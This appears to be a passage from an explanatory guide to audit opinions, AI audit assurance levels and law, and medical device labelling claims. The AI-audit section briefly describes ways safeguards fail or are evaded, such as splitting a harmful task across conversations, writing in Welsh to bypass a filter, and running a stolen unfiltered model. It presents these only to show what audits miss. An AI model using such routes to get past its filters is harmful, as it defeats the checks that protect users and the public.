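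Readers could easily mistake these descriptions for separate opinions. ISA 700's model report therefore states that the auditor does "not provide a separate opinion on these matters". The auditor must also avoid suggesting that an issue remains unresolved, because an unresolved material issue belongs in a qualified opinion. When the auditor disclaims an opinion, the report normally omits the section, since describing careful work on some items in detail could make the financial statements seem more credible than the auditor can support.

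### What the opinion leaves out

A clean opinion doesn't rule out fraud. An audit should give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are free of material misstatement from fraud or error, but fraud is harder to detect because people may collude, forge documents or override controls. The auditor studies the company's internal controls to plan the audit, but gives no opinion on how well they work unless that is a separate part of the job. The opinion also doesn't cover the rest of the annual report, such as the chief executive's letter (IAASB, *ISA 720 (Revised), The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Other Information*, 2015).

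Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the opinion gives no assurance about the company's future viability or about how efficiently or effectively managers have run it; even a badly run company can publish accurate accounts.

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what it thinks they deliver. In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap*, Porter (1993) surveyed auditors, company officers, financial professionals and members of the public in New Zealand about auditors' duties. She attributed 50 per cent of the gap to duties that people could reasonably expect but that the standards didn't require, 34 per cent to unreasonable expectations, and 16 per cent to auditors seeming to do their existing duties badly.

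The survey is old and covers one country, so the exact split may not hold today. But it suggests that clearer reports can solve only part of the problem, because they might correct unreasonable expectations but can't replace checks that auditors didn't make. When IAASB (2025) released the new going-concern standard, its chair, Tom Seidenstein, said the changes would "help narrow the expectation gap". The standard's extra audit work, such as looking for managers' bias, seems more likely to do that than another paragraph explaining that the auditor guarantees nothing.

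### Whether longer reports helped

Britain was early to require longer audit reports. From 2013, auditors of many large listed companies had to describe the main risks of misstatement, how they had applied materiality and what the audit covered. *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) compared companies covered by the rule with companies that weren't, before and after the change, and found no significant effect on audit fees, audit quality or how investors reacted to the reports.

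According to *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?* (Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson, 2023), investors already knew about the great majority of the risks that auditors described, because companies had disclosed them earlier. So a longer report can be accurate and specific and still give investors no new information.

Reid, Carcello and colleagues (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Impact of Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs*. They found that the quality of British companies' accounts improved after the reform, without a significant rise in audit costs. Perhaps auditors and managers took more care once they knew the auditor would describe the difficult judgements in public. But Britain expanded audit committee reports at the same time, so the changes to the auditor's report may not explain all of the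 improvement.

The benefit may also fade if auditors copy each other's descriptions. The IAASB warned in 2015 that key audit matters could become standardised and less useful, and told auditors to relate them to the company's own circumstances. Its staff still had this worry a decade later, when they considered the risk that sample wording in the IAASB's model sustainability reports would encourage boilerplate (IAASB, 2025). The new going-concern rules also call for auditors to avoid generic language when describing their work, but require the same disclaimer in nearly every report.

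### BF Borgers

An audit report also contains a claim about the audit itself, that the auditor followed the required standards. For American public companies, these are the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors. In May 2024 the American securities regulator, the SEC (2024), charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with falsely making this claim in reports included in more than 500 public company filings.

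The wider case covered audits and reviews in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. In that period, 369 clients used the firm's work in their filings, and the SEC found that at least 75 per cent of those filings contained work that fell short of the standards. On Borgers's instructions, staff copied documents from a client's earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as records of new work. The files included records of planning meetings that never took place and of approval by a second reviewer, although the firm had not obtained the reviews required before issuing a report.

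The clients' accounts may still have been accurate, but a BF Borgers report gave investors no good reason to believe so. Investors couldn't have spotted the problem from the report's wording, since an honest auditor would have used the same standard sentence. The evidence was in the firm's working papers, which investors don't see.

BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Both accepted a permanent ban on practising before the SEC as accountants.

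## Audit reports on AI systems

Financial auditors work with established accounting rules and standard forms of opinion, but someone who audits an AI developer has to decide what to examine, what to compare it with and what to call the result. Two auditors can make these choices very differently and both publish a favourable report.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 a group of researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The level indicates how far a reader can trust the auditor's conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

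| Level | Access | Duration | Subject | What the auditor takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of the model, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | One system | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals, unredacted safety cases, test logs, staff interviews | Months | One or more systems, and wider company practices | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
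| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and decision records | Several years | All the company's activities, unless agreed otherwise | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Continuous | The whole company, including its computing hardware | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the experts who designed the checks |

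At level 1, an auditor might query a model for three weeks and report, "We found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." At level 2, the auditor would also rerun some of the company's tests and check that the audited model is the one customers use. This could expose a company that publishes only its best results, but not one that hides a whole training run. Level 4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as the United States and China checking each other's compliance with an agreement.

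The researchers estimated, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible.

The main obstacle to ruling out deception is confirming completeness, meaning that the company has left out nothing important. This is hard because some important events are very small, such as an employee switching off a safety feature or carrying a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors could track the company's use of computing power, since a large secret training run would leave a gap in the totals, but the methods for this are immature.

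Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records that would reassure outsiders also contain trade secrets and information useful to thieves. Testers have tried secure computing systems that protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. At these levels, the auditor also has to keep the conclusion up to date as the company changes its software. The researchers guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

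### "Limited assurance" in two senses

The researchers call level 1 "limited assurance", a term accountants already use for something else. In both senses the auditor does less work, and the sample conclusion about cyberattacks resembles the accountants' "nothing has come to our attention". But an accountant can't give limited assurance without suitable criteria, and can't accept managers' statements in place of other evidence that should be available, whereas a level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The researchers acknowledge that such work wouldn't count as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

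The AALs also tie the level of confidence to the scope of the audit, while accountants keep the two separate. An accountant can give limited or reasonable assurance about the same set of figures. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 gives the reader more confidence, but it also widens the subject from one system to the company's practices.

No AAL matches reasonable assurance exactly. A financial audit should give reasonable assurance against both fraud and error, whereas a level 2 auditor assumes that nobody is actively deceiving them. Level 3 is closer, but the researchers doubted that anyone could provide it yet. An auditor might still be able to give reasonable assurance on a narrow claim, such as that a company ran the tests it promised before one release.

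An investor who knows the accounting term "limited assurance" would probably infer too much from it on a level 1 report. The auditor could avoid this by writing "AAL-1", describing the work, and using "limited assurance" only for engagements that follow the accounting standard.

### Mistaking a part for the whole

An auditor can be right about one system and leave readers with the wrong idea of the company. The researchers call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. They are easy to imagine at the company whose assistant refused 1,000 harmful requests:

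- **Portfolio blindness:** the auditor examines the public assistant, while staff use a more powerful version without the filter.
- **Configuration drift:** version 4.1 stays the same, but the company loosens the filter or gives the model access to the web.
- **Unsafe combinations:** the assistant refuses a harmful task in one conversation, so an attacker splits the task among several.
- **Mismatched security:** the website is well defended but the stored model isn't, and a thief can run a stolen copy with no filter at all.

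The auditor's finding about version 4.1 stays true in every case, which makes the error hard to spot.

The researchers propose treating the company as the main subject of the audit. That would help a regulator, who needs to know about the unfiltered internal version. It is less clearly right for a hospital that wants to buy one product, and a level 1 audit, which takes a few weeks, would leave little time for each part of a whole company. A narrow audit is fine if the conclusion is equally narrow and the report lists what the auditor left out.

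An audit finding about one use of a product can sound like a finding about the whole product. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced the results of an audit by ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and quoted its finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had examined one use, ready-made assessments for candidates early in their careers. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read the audit report, objected that it couldn't support a conclusion about HireVue's assessments in general. The audit hadn't covered the most criticized features, such as the analysis of candidates' faces.

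HireVue was giving up facial analysis anyway, so there was a case for leaving it out of the audit. But someone who read only the quoted sentence would have thought it applied to all of HireVue's assessments. An auditor can reduce this risk by putting the scope in the same sentence as the conclusion. The researchers also suggest that when a company publishes a summary of an audit, the auditor should attest that the summary is fair.

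### Findings that lapse

A financial auditor's opinion covers a period that has ended, so it doesn't go out of date the way an AI audit can. Readers of an AI audit usually want to know about the system they will use next month.

The researchers therefore propose that each certification state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the system. If one of these changes materially, the certification would be downgraded or flagged until somebody reviews it. For the invented company, the auditor might write: "This conclusion applies to version 4.1 with the filter on, offered through the company's website. It lapses on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model or the filter or gives the model new tools."

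Fixed expiry dates on certificates don't work well by themselves. Suppose material changes to a system happen at random, once a month on average. The chance that none has happened after *t* months is *e*⁻ᵗ, which is 37 per cent after one month and 5 per cent after three. If a certificate were valid for a year, the system would almost certainly change materially before it expired.

Deciding which changes are material is difficult. AI has no agreed threshold like the auditor's £500,000 in the earlier example. Customers would soon ignore suspensions of the certificate if every small edit to the assistant's instructions triggered one. But if only a new model did, the company could remove the filter and keep its certificate. A level 1 auditor finishes after a few weeks, and so would also depend on the company to report changes.

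Even if a finding doesn't expire automatically, an auditor can at least date it. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported on how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. METR described the system as of 21 July and disclosed that the testing had lasted three weeks.

### What an opinion on an AI system would look like

Suppose the assistant company publishes a release policy in which it promises to test every new version for dangerous abilities, keep the filter on for all customers, and repeat the tests after each update. An auditor could use the accountants' types of opinion to report whether the company followed the policy in 2026.

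| Opinion | What the auditor found | Key wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | No material departure from the policy | "complied, in all material respects, with its release policy" |
| Qualified, policy broken | The company skipped the tests after one significant update | "except for" the missing tests, it complied |
| Qualified, evidence missing | The company had lost the test records for one version | "except for the possible effects of" the lost records, it complied |
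| Adverse | The filter was off for business customers, who send most of the requests | "did not comply" |
| Disclaimer | The company wouldn't let the auditor check that the versions it tested were the ones it sold | "we do not express an opinion" |

The line between "material" and "pervasive" is harder to draw for AI systems than in accounting. A £140,000 error in a company's stock figure stays at £140,000. If an AI system's filter fails only in Welsh, the failure might affect one request in a thousand and look like a minor exception. But any attacker with translation software can write in Welsh, so they could use that exception to bypass the filter entirely. An auditor concerned with accidents can reasonably weigh a fault by how many users it affects, but for deliberate misuse, how easily someone can find and exploit the fault matters more.

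One proposal is that auditors make "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without a good reason, and it cites the accounting standard ISA 705 as a precedent. But ISA 705 is more cautious, reserving adverse opinions for misstatements that the auditor has found. This is better calibrated, since a company that refuses access might be hiding a dangerous model or might only be protecting a trade secret. Disclaiming an opinion would still create bad publicity, so the company would have some reason to cooperate.

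None of these opinions would establish that the assistant is safe, because the auditor compared the company's conduct with the company's own policy, which might be weak. An opinion that the assistant is "safe" would need criteria for safety, and the researchers found no set for frontier AI that was both widely accepted and detailed enough. Without such criteria, the accountants' rules would not allow even limited assurance.

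A company's own policy can serve as the criteria if it is specific, complete and available to readers. "We take appropriate steps before release" would fail because two competent auditors could disagree about what is appropriate. If the policy is too vague, the auditor can still carry out a stated list of checks and report the results without a conclusion, which accountants call agreed-upon procedures. Many current AI evaluations do roughly this. "We sent 1,000 requests and the assistant refused them all" is less impressive than an audit opinion, but it doesn't require an agreed definition of safety.

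### Certificates, controls reports and bias audits

Companies also obtain other documents from outside assessors, and buyers can easily mistake them for opinions on a system.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The assessor checks whether the organisation has the required policies, responsibilities and ways of assessing risk, and whether it uses them. An organisation that meets these requirements can still build a model that fails. "Our AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" is a fair claim if the certificate covers the relevant part of the business. "Our AI is certified" suggests that somebody tested the AI, which the standard doesn't require.

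A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on a service provider's controls. The auditor compares them with criteria for security and, if the provider chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, often several months. A report of either type might show that only approved staff can reach customers' conversations with a chatbot, but it would not normally show whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

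Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an attempt to fill this gap. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and the AI certification company AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination together with a certificate called AIUC-1, which involves technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Quarterly retesting is a sensible response to configuration drift, but if a system changes materially once a month, the results would usually be out of date before the next round.

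New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit before employers use certain automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool picks 120 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women, the rates are 30 and 20 per cent, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.67. The employer has to publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer who says its tool "passed" the audit is overclaiming. The required figures also don't show whether the tool picks good employees, or how it treats older or disabled applicants.

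### The White House Accord

Six developers promised outside audits, internal controls and a review by an independent board committee in an accord with the White House dated 29 September 2026. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (some accounts of the signing name its AI business, xAI). Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

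The accord had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the dates that the companies agreed in December:

| Date | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for building technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Settle the minimum internal standards that the safeguards must meet, and try to convene the independent board committee |

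The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably use. This could work well if the auditors point out vague standards while there is still time to change them. But an auditor that helps write the standards would be judging its own work. Since the standards are internal, six favourable reports might each mean something different.

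The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan reports that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. On 1 January a company could truthfully announce that it has an external safety auditor, but the announcement would show only that it has signed a contract.

### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits from 1 January 2028. The requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York already had similar laws but don't require an annual independent audit.

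The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on safety frameworks
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including the senior staff responsible
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- their conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages such conflicts
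- the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The section requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It lists the topics the framework must address, but leaves the developer to set its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. So a favourable report will mean roughly that the developer did what it promised, and a developer that promises less will get one more easily.

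An important exception is that the same section forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section should therefore compare the developer's public safety claims with its internal evidence. The auditor will be entitled to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can insist on showing them at its offices and restrict note-taking.

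"Substantially complied" is an unfortunate phrase, similar to "in substantial compliance", which the accountants' standard-setter discourages. The Act does at least require the report to list the material deviations. But it doesn't require the auditor to state a level of assurance, so readers will have to work out from the description of methods whether the conclusion rests on three weeks of interviews or a year of testing.

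The 2025 proposal for "audit cards" would add some of the missing context by having evaluation reports describe the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the access and resources, the integrity of the process and any review of the work. The Illinois list covers the people and methods fairly well. It doesn't explicitly require auditors to disclose what the developer refused to show them or whether anyone outside the audit team checked the work, though they could volunteer both.

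Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. Unlike in the researchers' proposal, the auditor doesn't have to confirm that the summary is fair, so a case like HireVue's could happen again. But readers will be able to compare the summary with the redacted report, and the developer must explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows.

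Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum first penalty is about the price of one level 2 audit, and no more than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the audit rule covers.

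### Who sets the rules for auditors

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but neither is settled yet for frontier AI. The White House Accord leaves more undefined. Desai complains that it doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its safeguards, agree a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, and it would still have kept its promise as fully as a developer that invited a searching examination.

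Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, also calls for rules, partly so that careless auditors can't undercut careful ones.

Both have a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which offers accredited AI assurance, and rules that favour accredited firms would probably bring it business. The qualifications such firms propose therefore deserve careful scrutiny, since a demanding accreditation scheme could exclude small groups of technical specialists who understand the models better. But the complaint about the accord is easy to check and looks correct. Desai also accepts that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

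The January researchers propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw the credentials of bad auditors. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Such a body wouldn't catch everything, since BF Borgers did its fake audits under the accounting board's oversight, but it could at least inspect auditors' working papers.

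Payment is a harder problem. Illinois forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. A firm that audited only the six Accord companies, for equal fees, would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each. The researchers suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit. They would prefer a system in which developers don't pay their auditors directly, but haven't settled on a specific one.

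## Intended use and performance claims on medical device labels

An auditor can often judge an AI developer only against the developer's own policy. American medical device law also starts from the company's own words, but there they affect how much evidence the company must produce. The Food and Drug Administration determines a product's intended use partly from the manufacturer's statements about it. A manufacturer whose claims go beyond the use it has evidence for may be selling the product unlawfully, even if the claims later prove true.

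Suppose an app films an older person getting out of a chair and walking ten feet.

| What the seller claims | What the evidence has to show |
| --- | --- |
| It times the walk | The times match a stopwatch |
| It identifies people likely to fall | The people it flags fall more often over the following months |
| It detects early signs of Alzheimer's disease | Its results match diagnoses that specialists made independently |

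The code could be identical in all three cases. The first claim might not need FDA review before sale, but the third almost certainly would.

### How the FDA decides what a product is for

The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the label. Labels, advertisements and spoken statements can show this intent, and so can the product's design or the way the company sells it. The FDA made the role of design and sales more explicit in 2021. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect* (2021) explains that the old rule treated a manufacturer's expressions as determining its intent, while the new one treats them as one kind of evidence. A company therefore can't avoid regulation just by keeping its label vague. For authorised devices, however, the FDA won't infer a new intended use solely because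 the company knows that doctors use the device for it.

The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory warns in *AI Claims* that a single verb, such as "detect", "predict" or "screen", can turn health software into a regulated device, even if the company did not intend it to.

A device's intended use is its general purpose, such as analysing photographs of the retina. Its indications for use are narrower and name the disease and the patients, as in "to detect diabetic eye disease in adults with diabetes". Software that works for its indications may still be unproven in children, although its intended use would be the same.

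### Registered, cleared, authorised and approved

| Word | What happened | What a reader can infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered | The company gave the FDA details of its business | Nothing about whether the product works |
| Cleared | The company filed a premarket notification, or 510(k), and the FDA found the device substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale | It is about as safe and effective as the older device |
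| Granted (De Novo) | The FDA reviewed a new kind of device of low or moderate risk and set rules for that kind | With those rules, there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Approved | The FDA reviewed a full application, usually for a high-risk device | The evidence gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective for its stated use |

"Reasonable assurance" here is the FDA's legal standard, not the financial auditor's level of assurance. "Authorised" covers the last three rows, but it can also refer to an emergency authorisation, which requires the FDA to find only that a product *may* be effective, so a buyer who reads "FDA authorised" should ask which kind of authorisation the product has.

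A company that presents clearance as official approval breaks the law. *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that a finding of substantial equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval". Suggesting otherwise is misbranding, the legal term for false, misleading or missing labelling. Under a neighbouring rule, *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number*, presenting registration as approval is also misbranding.

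FDA clearance rests on a comparison with an older device, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, in a chain going back to products on sale before 28 May 1976. Someone who reads that a cleared device is "approved" will reasonably assume that the FDA assessed whether it is safe and effective in its own right. Clearance is evidence, but it is weaker than such an assessment, and how much weaker depends on the older device.

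The FDA authorises nearly all medical AI devices through clearance or De Novo rather than approval, so calling them "FDA approved" is wrong. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, 84 through clearance and two through De Novo.

### The European rule

Article 7 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation bans misleading claims more directly. It covers labels, instructions and advertising, including names and pictures, and forbids a manufacturer to:

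- credit a device with functions or properties it doesn't have
- create a false impression about treatment, diagnosis, functions or properties
- fail to mention a likely risk of using the device as intended
- suggest uses outside the intended purpose that the conformity assessment covered

The third ban covers omissions. The FDA has taken a similar view, warning in archived advice that a label that omits certain consequences may be as deceptive as one full of extravagant claims. The fourth ban links each claim to a particular assessment, much as American law does.

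The EU defines a device's intended purpose by the manufacturer's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. The FDA can also consider the device's design, which makes it harder for a company to disclaim a use for which the device is plainly suited. The term "CE marked" also needs care, because the mark is the manufacturer's own declaration that the device meets EU rules. For riskier devices, an independent body must provide certification before the manufacturer can apply the mark, but no EU agency approves the device.

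### Contraindications, warnings and precautions

Limiting statements on device labels come in grades, which the FDA set out in labelling guidance from 1991. The examples here are for an invented program that checks photographs of the retina for an eye disease.

| Grade | What triggers it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contraindication | The risk of use clearly outweighs any possible benefit, because of a known hazard and not a theoretical one | "Do not use to decide whether a patient with sudden loss of sight needs urgent care." |
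| Warning | There is reasonable evidence linking the device to a serious hazard, even without proof that the device causes it | "The software has missed disease in patients with cataracts. A specialist should examine them." |
| Precaution | The user needs to take special care for safe and effective use | "Retake blurred photographs before running the analysis." |

The grades let a manufacturer warn people early without overstating what it knows. It can add a warning after a suspicious pattern of missed cases, but a contraindication requires a known hazard. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't fit any grade very well, since it names no hazard and no action for the user to take.

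### Reporting diagnostic performance

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Neither figure means much until the reader knows whom the study included and how the researchers decided who had the disease.

The second of these is the reference standard. For the eye program, it might be a full examination by a specialist. If the researchers compare the program with another program or a single doctor's opinion, they are measuring agreement, and both could be wrong. In its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA recommends the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" for this case. These are calculated the same way as sensitivity and specificity, so the different names serve only to keep readers from mistaking agreement for accuracy.

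Suppose the manufacturer tests the eye program on 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease. The program flags 45 of the 50 and clears 855 of the other 950, so sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 88 to 92 per cent for specificity, but about 79 to 96 per cent for sensitivity, because only 50 people had the disease. "Tested on 1,000 patients" therefore makes the sensitivity figure seem more precise than it is.

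Subgroups contain even fewer patients. If ten of the 50 patients were over 80 and the program caught seven of them, its sensitivity in that group is 70 per cent, with an interval of about 40 to 89 per cent. The manufacturer can't honestly claim that the program works equally well in the over-80s, or that the study showed it works worse. It should print the numbers and state that the study was too small to tell.

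Doctors and patients usually want to know something else, namely how likely it is that a person the program flags has the disease. This is the positive predictive value. With prevalence *π*, it is

sensitivity × *π* / [sensitivity × *π* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *π*)]

Here is the same program, at exactly 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity, used on 10,000 people in two places:

| | Routine eye tests, 1% prevalence | Specialist clinic, 20% prevalence |
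| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Missed | 10 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 990 | 800 |
| Chance that a flagged person has the disease | 8.3% | 69.2% |
| Chance that a cleared person is healthy | 99.9% | 97.3% |

In routine eye tests, 11 of every 12 alarms are false. A manufacturer that ran its study on equal numbers of sick and healthy people would have found that 90 per cent of alarms were correct. It could truthfully print that figure, but the figure would mislead opticians about how often alarms are correct in routine tests.

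"Accuracy", the share of all results that are correct, is even easier to misuse. The program is 90 per cent accurate in both settings. At 1 per cent prevalence, a program that cleared everybody would be 99 per cent accurate but would never find a case.

The table also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but they often differ. Specialist clinics see more advanced disease, which is usually easier to spot. Outside researchers found, for instance, that a sepsis alarm from the records company Epic did much worse at their hospital than Epic had reported.

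### The FDA's draft advice on AI labels

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends telling users that the device contains AI, what the AI does, what its inputs and outputs are, what data the manufacturer used to develop and test it, how well it performed, and what its limitations are. McDermott's *FDA Reveals AI Development Cheat Sheet via Draft Guidances* notes that the format and reading level should suit each kind of user.

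The word "validation" has probably misled many buyers. AI developers often use it for a step in tuning a model, when they can still change the model to get better results. In device law, it means objective evidence that the product consistently meets the requirements of a specific intended use. "Validated on 50,000 images" could describe either, so in its draft the FDA asks manufacturers not to use the word for tuning in their submissions.

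It also asks manufacturers to describe any settings that users can change, such as the threshold for an alert. The performance figures on a label apply only to the setting at which they were measured. If a hospital adjusts the eye program to catch more disease, sensitivity might rise to 95 per cent while specificity falls to 80 per cent. At 1 per cent prevalence, the chance that a flagged person has the disease would drop from 8.3 to 4.6 per cent.

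The FDA encourages manufacturers to put the main facts in a model card, and includes a completed sample in an appendix. McDermott stresses that the sample is only an example. AI developers publish model cards too, but no regulator reviews them first. For the invented eye program, a card that followed the draft's advice might include:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Use | Flags possible disease in retinal photographs of adults; a clinician makes the diagnosis |
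| User and setting | Trained staff in eye clinics |
| Input | Photographs from the two camera models listed in the instructions |
| Test data | 1,000 adults at three clinics, none of them used in development; specialists examined every patient |
| Performance | Sensitivity 90% (79–96), specificity 90% (88–92), at the default threshold |
| Subgroups | Over 80: 7 of 10 cases found, too few to judge |
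| Limits | Not tested in children; has missed disease in patients with cataracts |
| Version | 2.3, with the date of its last change |

A reader could check most of these entries against the test records, which is more than can be done with "clinically proven AI".

The version matters because AI devices keep changing after they reach the market. Innolitics found that 12 of the 84 clearances in the second quarter of 2026 were for changes to previously cleared devices, including new outputs and new groups of patients. The FDA can also authorise a manufacturer's plan for certain future changes, so that the manufacturer doesn't need to apply again for each one. This saves time, but unless the manufacturer also updates the label, a hospital may be running a version whose performance differs from the printed figures.

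The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. An earlier FDA agenda put the final version on its B-list, which is for documents the agency publishes if it has the resources. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is now a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Like the draft, the final version will not bind manufacturers, but a company that ignores it can expect more questions from reviewers.

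### How much manufacturers publish

The FDA publishes a summary for each device it clears. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023. Only 24 per cent of the summaries reported sensitivity, and 22 per cent reported specificity. Nearly half omitted the study design, and more than 95 per cent gave no demographic information about the patients. Only three reported any effect on patients' health.

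*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored summaries for 1,012 AI devices on 17 items, such as the source of the training data and the accuracy of the results. The average score was 3.3. Scores rose by less than one point after the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for good practice in 2021.

These results look bad partly because some devices, such as programs that sharpen scans or measure the size of a heart chamber, have no sensitivity to report, so 100 per cent was never possible. The public summary is also a separate document from the label, and manufacturers may have given the FDA or their customers far more information than the public can see. The missing demographic data are harder to excuse, because almost any device that analyses patients could perform differently in different groups. Hospitals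 often can't compare products before talking to a salesperson.

### Two warning letters

SeniorLife Technologies, a small company near Seattle, sold an app much like the one that films people walking. It had registered the app as equipment for measuring exercise, a category that normally needs no review before sale. But the company made broader claims on its website, according to the FDA's August 2025 letter, *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025). It advertised a five-minute iPad test "to detect early signs of Alzheimer's" and software that gives "a quick pre-diagnosis".

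A family that hears a relative may have Alzheimer's will probably not notice the "pre-" in "pre-diagnosis", even though it sounds like a hedge. The FDA treated screening and diagnosis as a new intended use that needed its own submission, which SeniorLife hadn't made. Six months earlier, the agency had sent a similar letter to Exer Labs over the slogan "Use Clinical AI to Diagnose and Treat MSK [musculoskeletal] Disorders" (FDA, *Exer Labs, Inc*, 2025).

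SeniorLife's website also displayed "FDA Certified", and the app stores it linked to showed the FDA's logo and "FDA Approved". The FDA had neither certified nor approved the product. Its inspectors found that the company had no procedures for handling complaints and had never done a quality audit.

The FDA did not test whether the app could detect Alzheimer's, and didn't need to, because the company has to produce the evidence before it makes the claim. Advertisers of ordinary products must also hold evidence for their factual claims, but they don't normally have to show it to a regulator first. The FDA asked SeniorLife to stop selling the app for these uses and to reply within 15 business days. The FDA uses a close-out letter to confirm that a company has fixed the problems, but it appears not to have published one for either SeniorLife or Exer.

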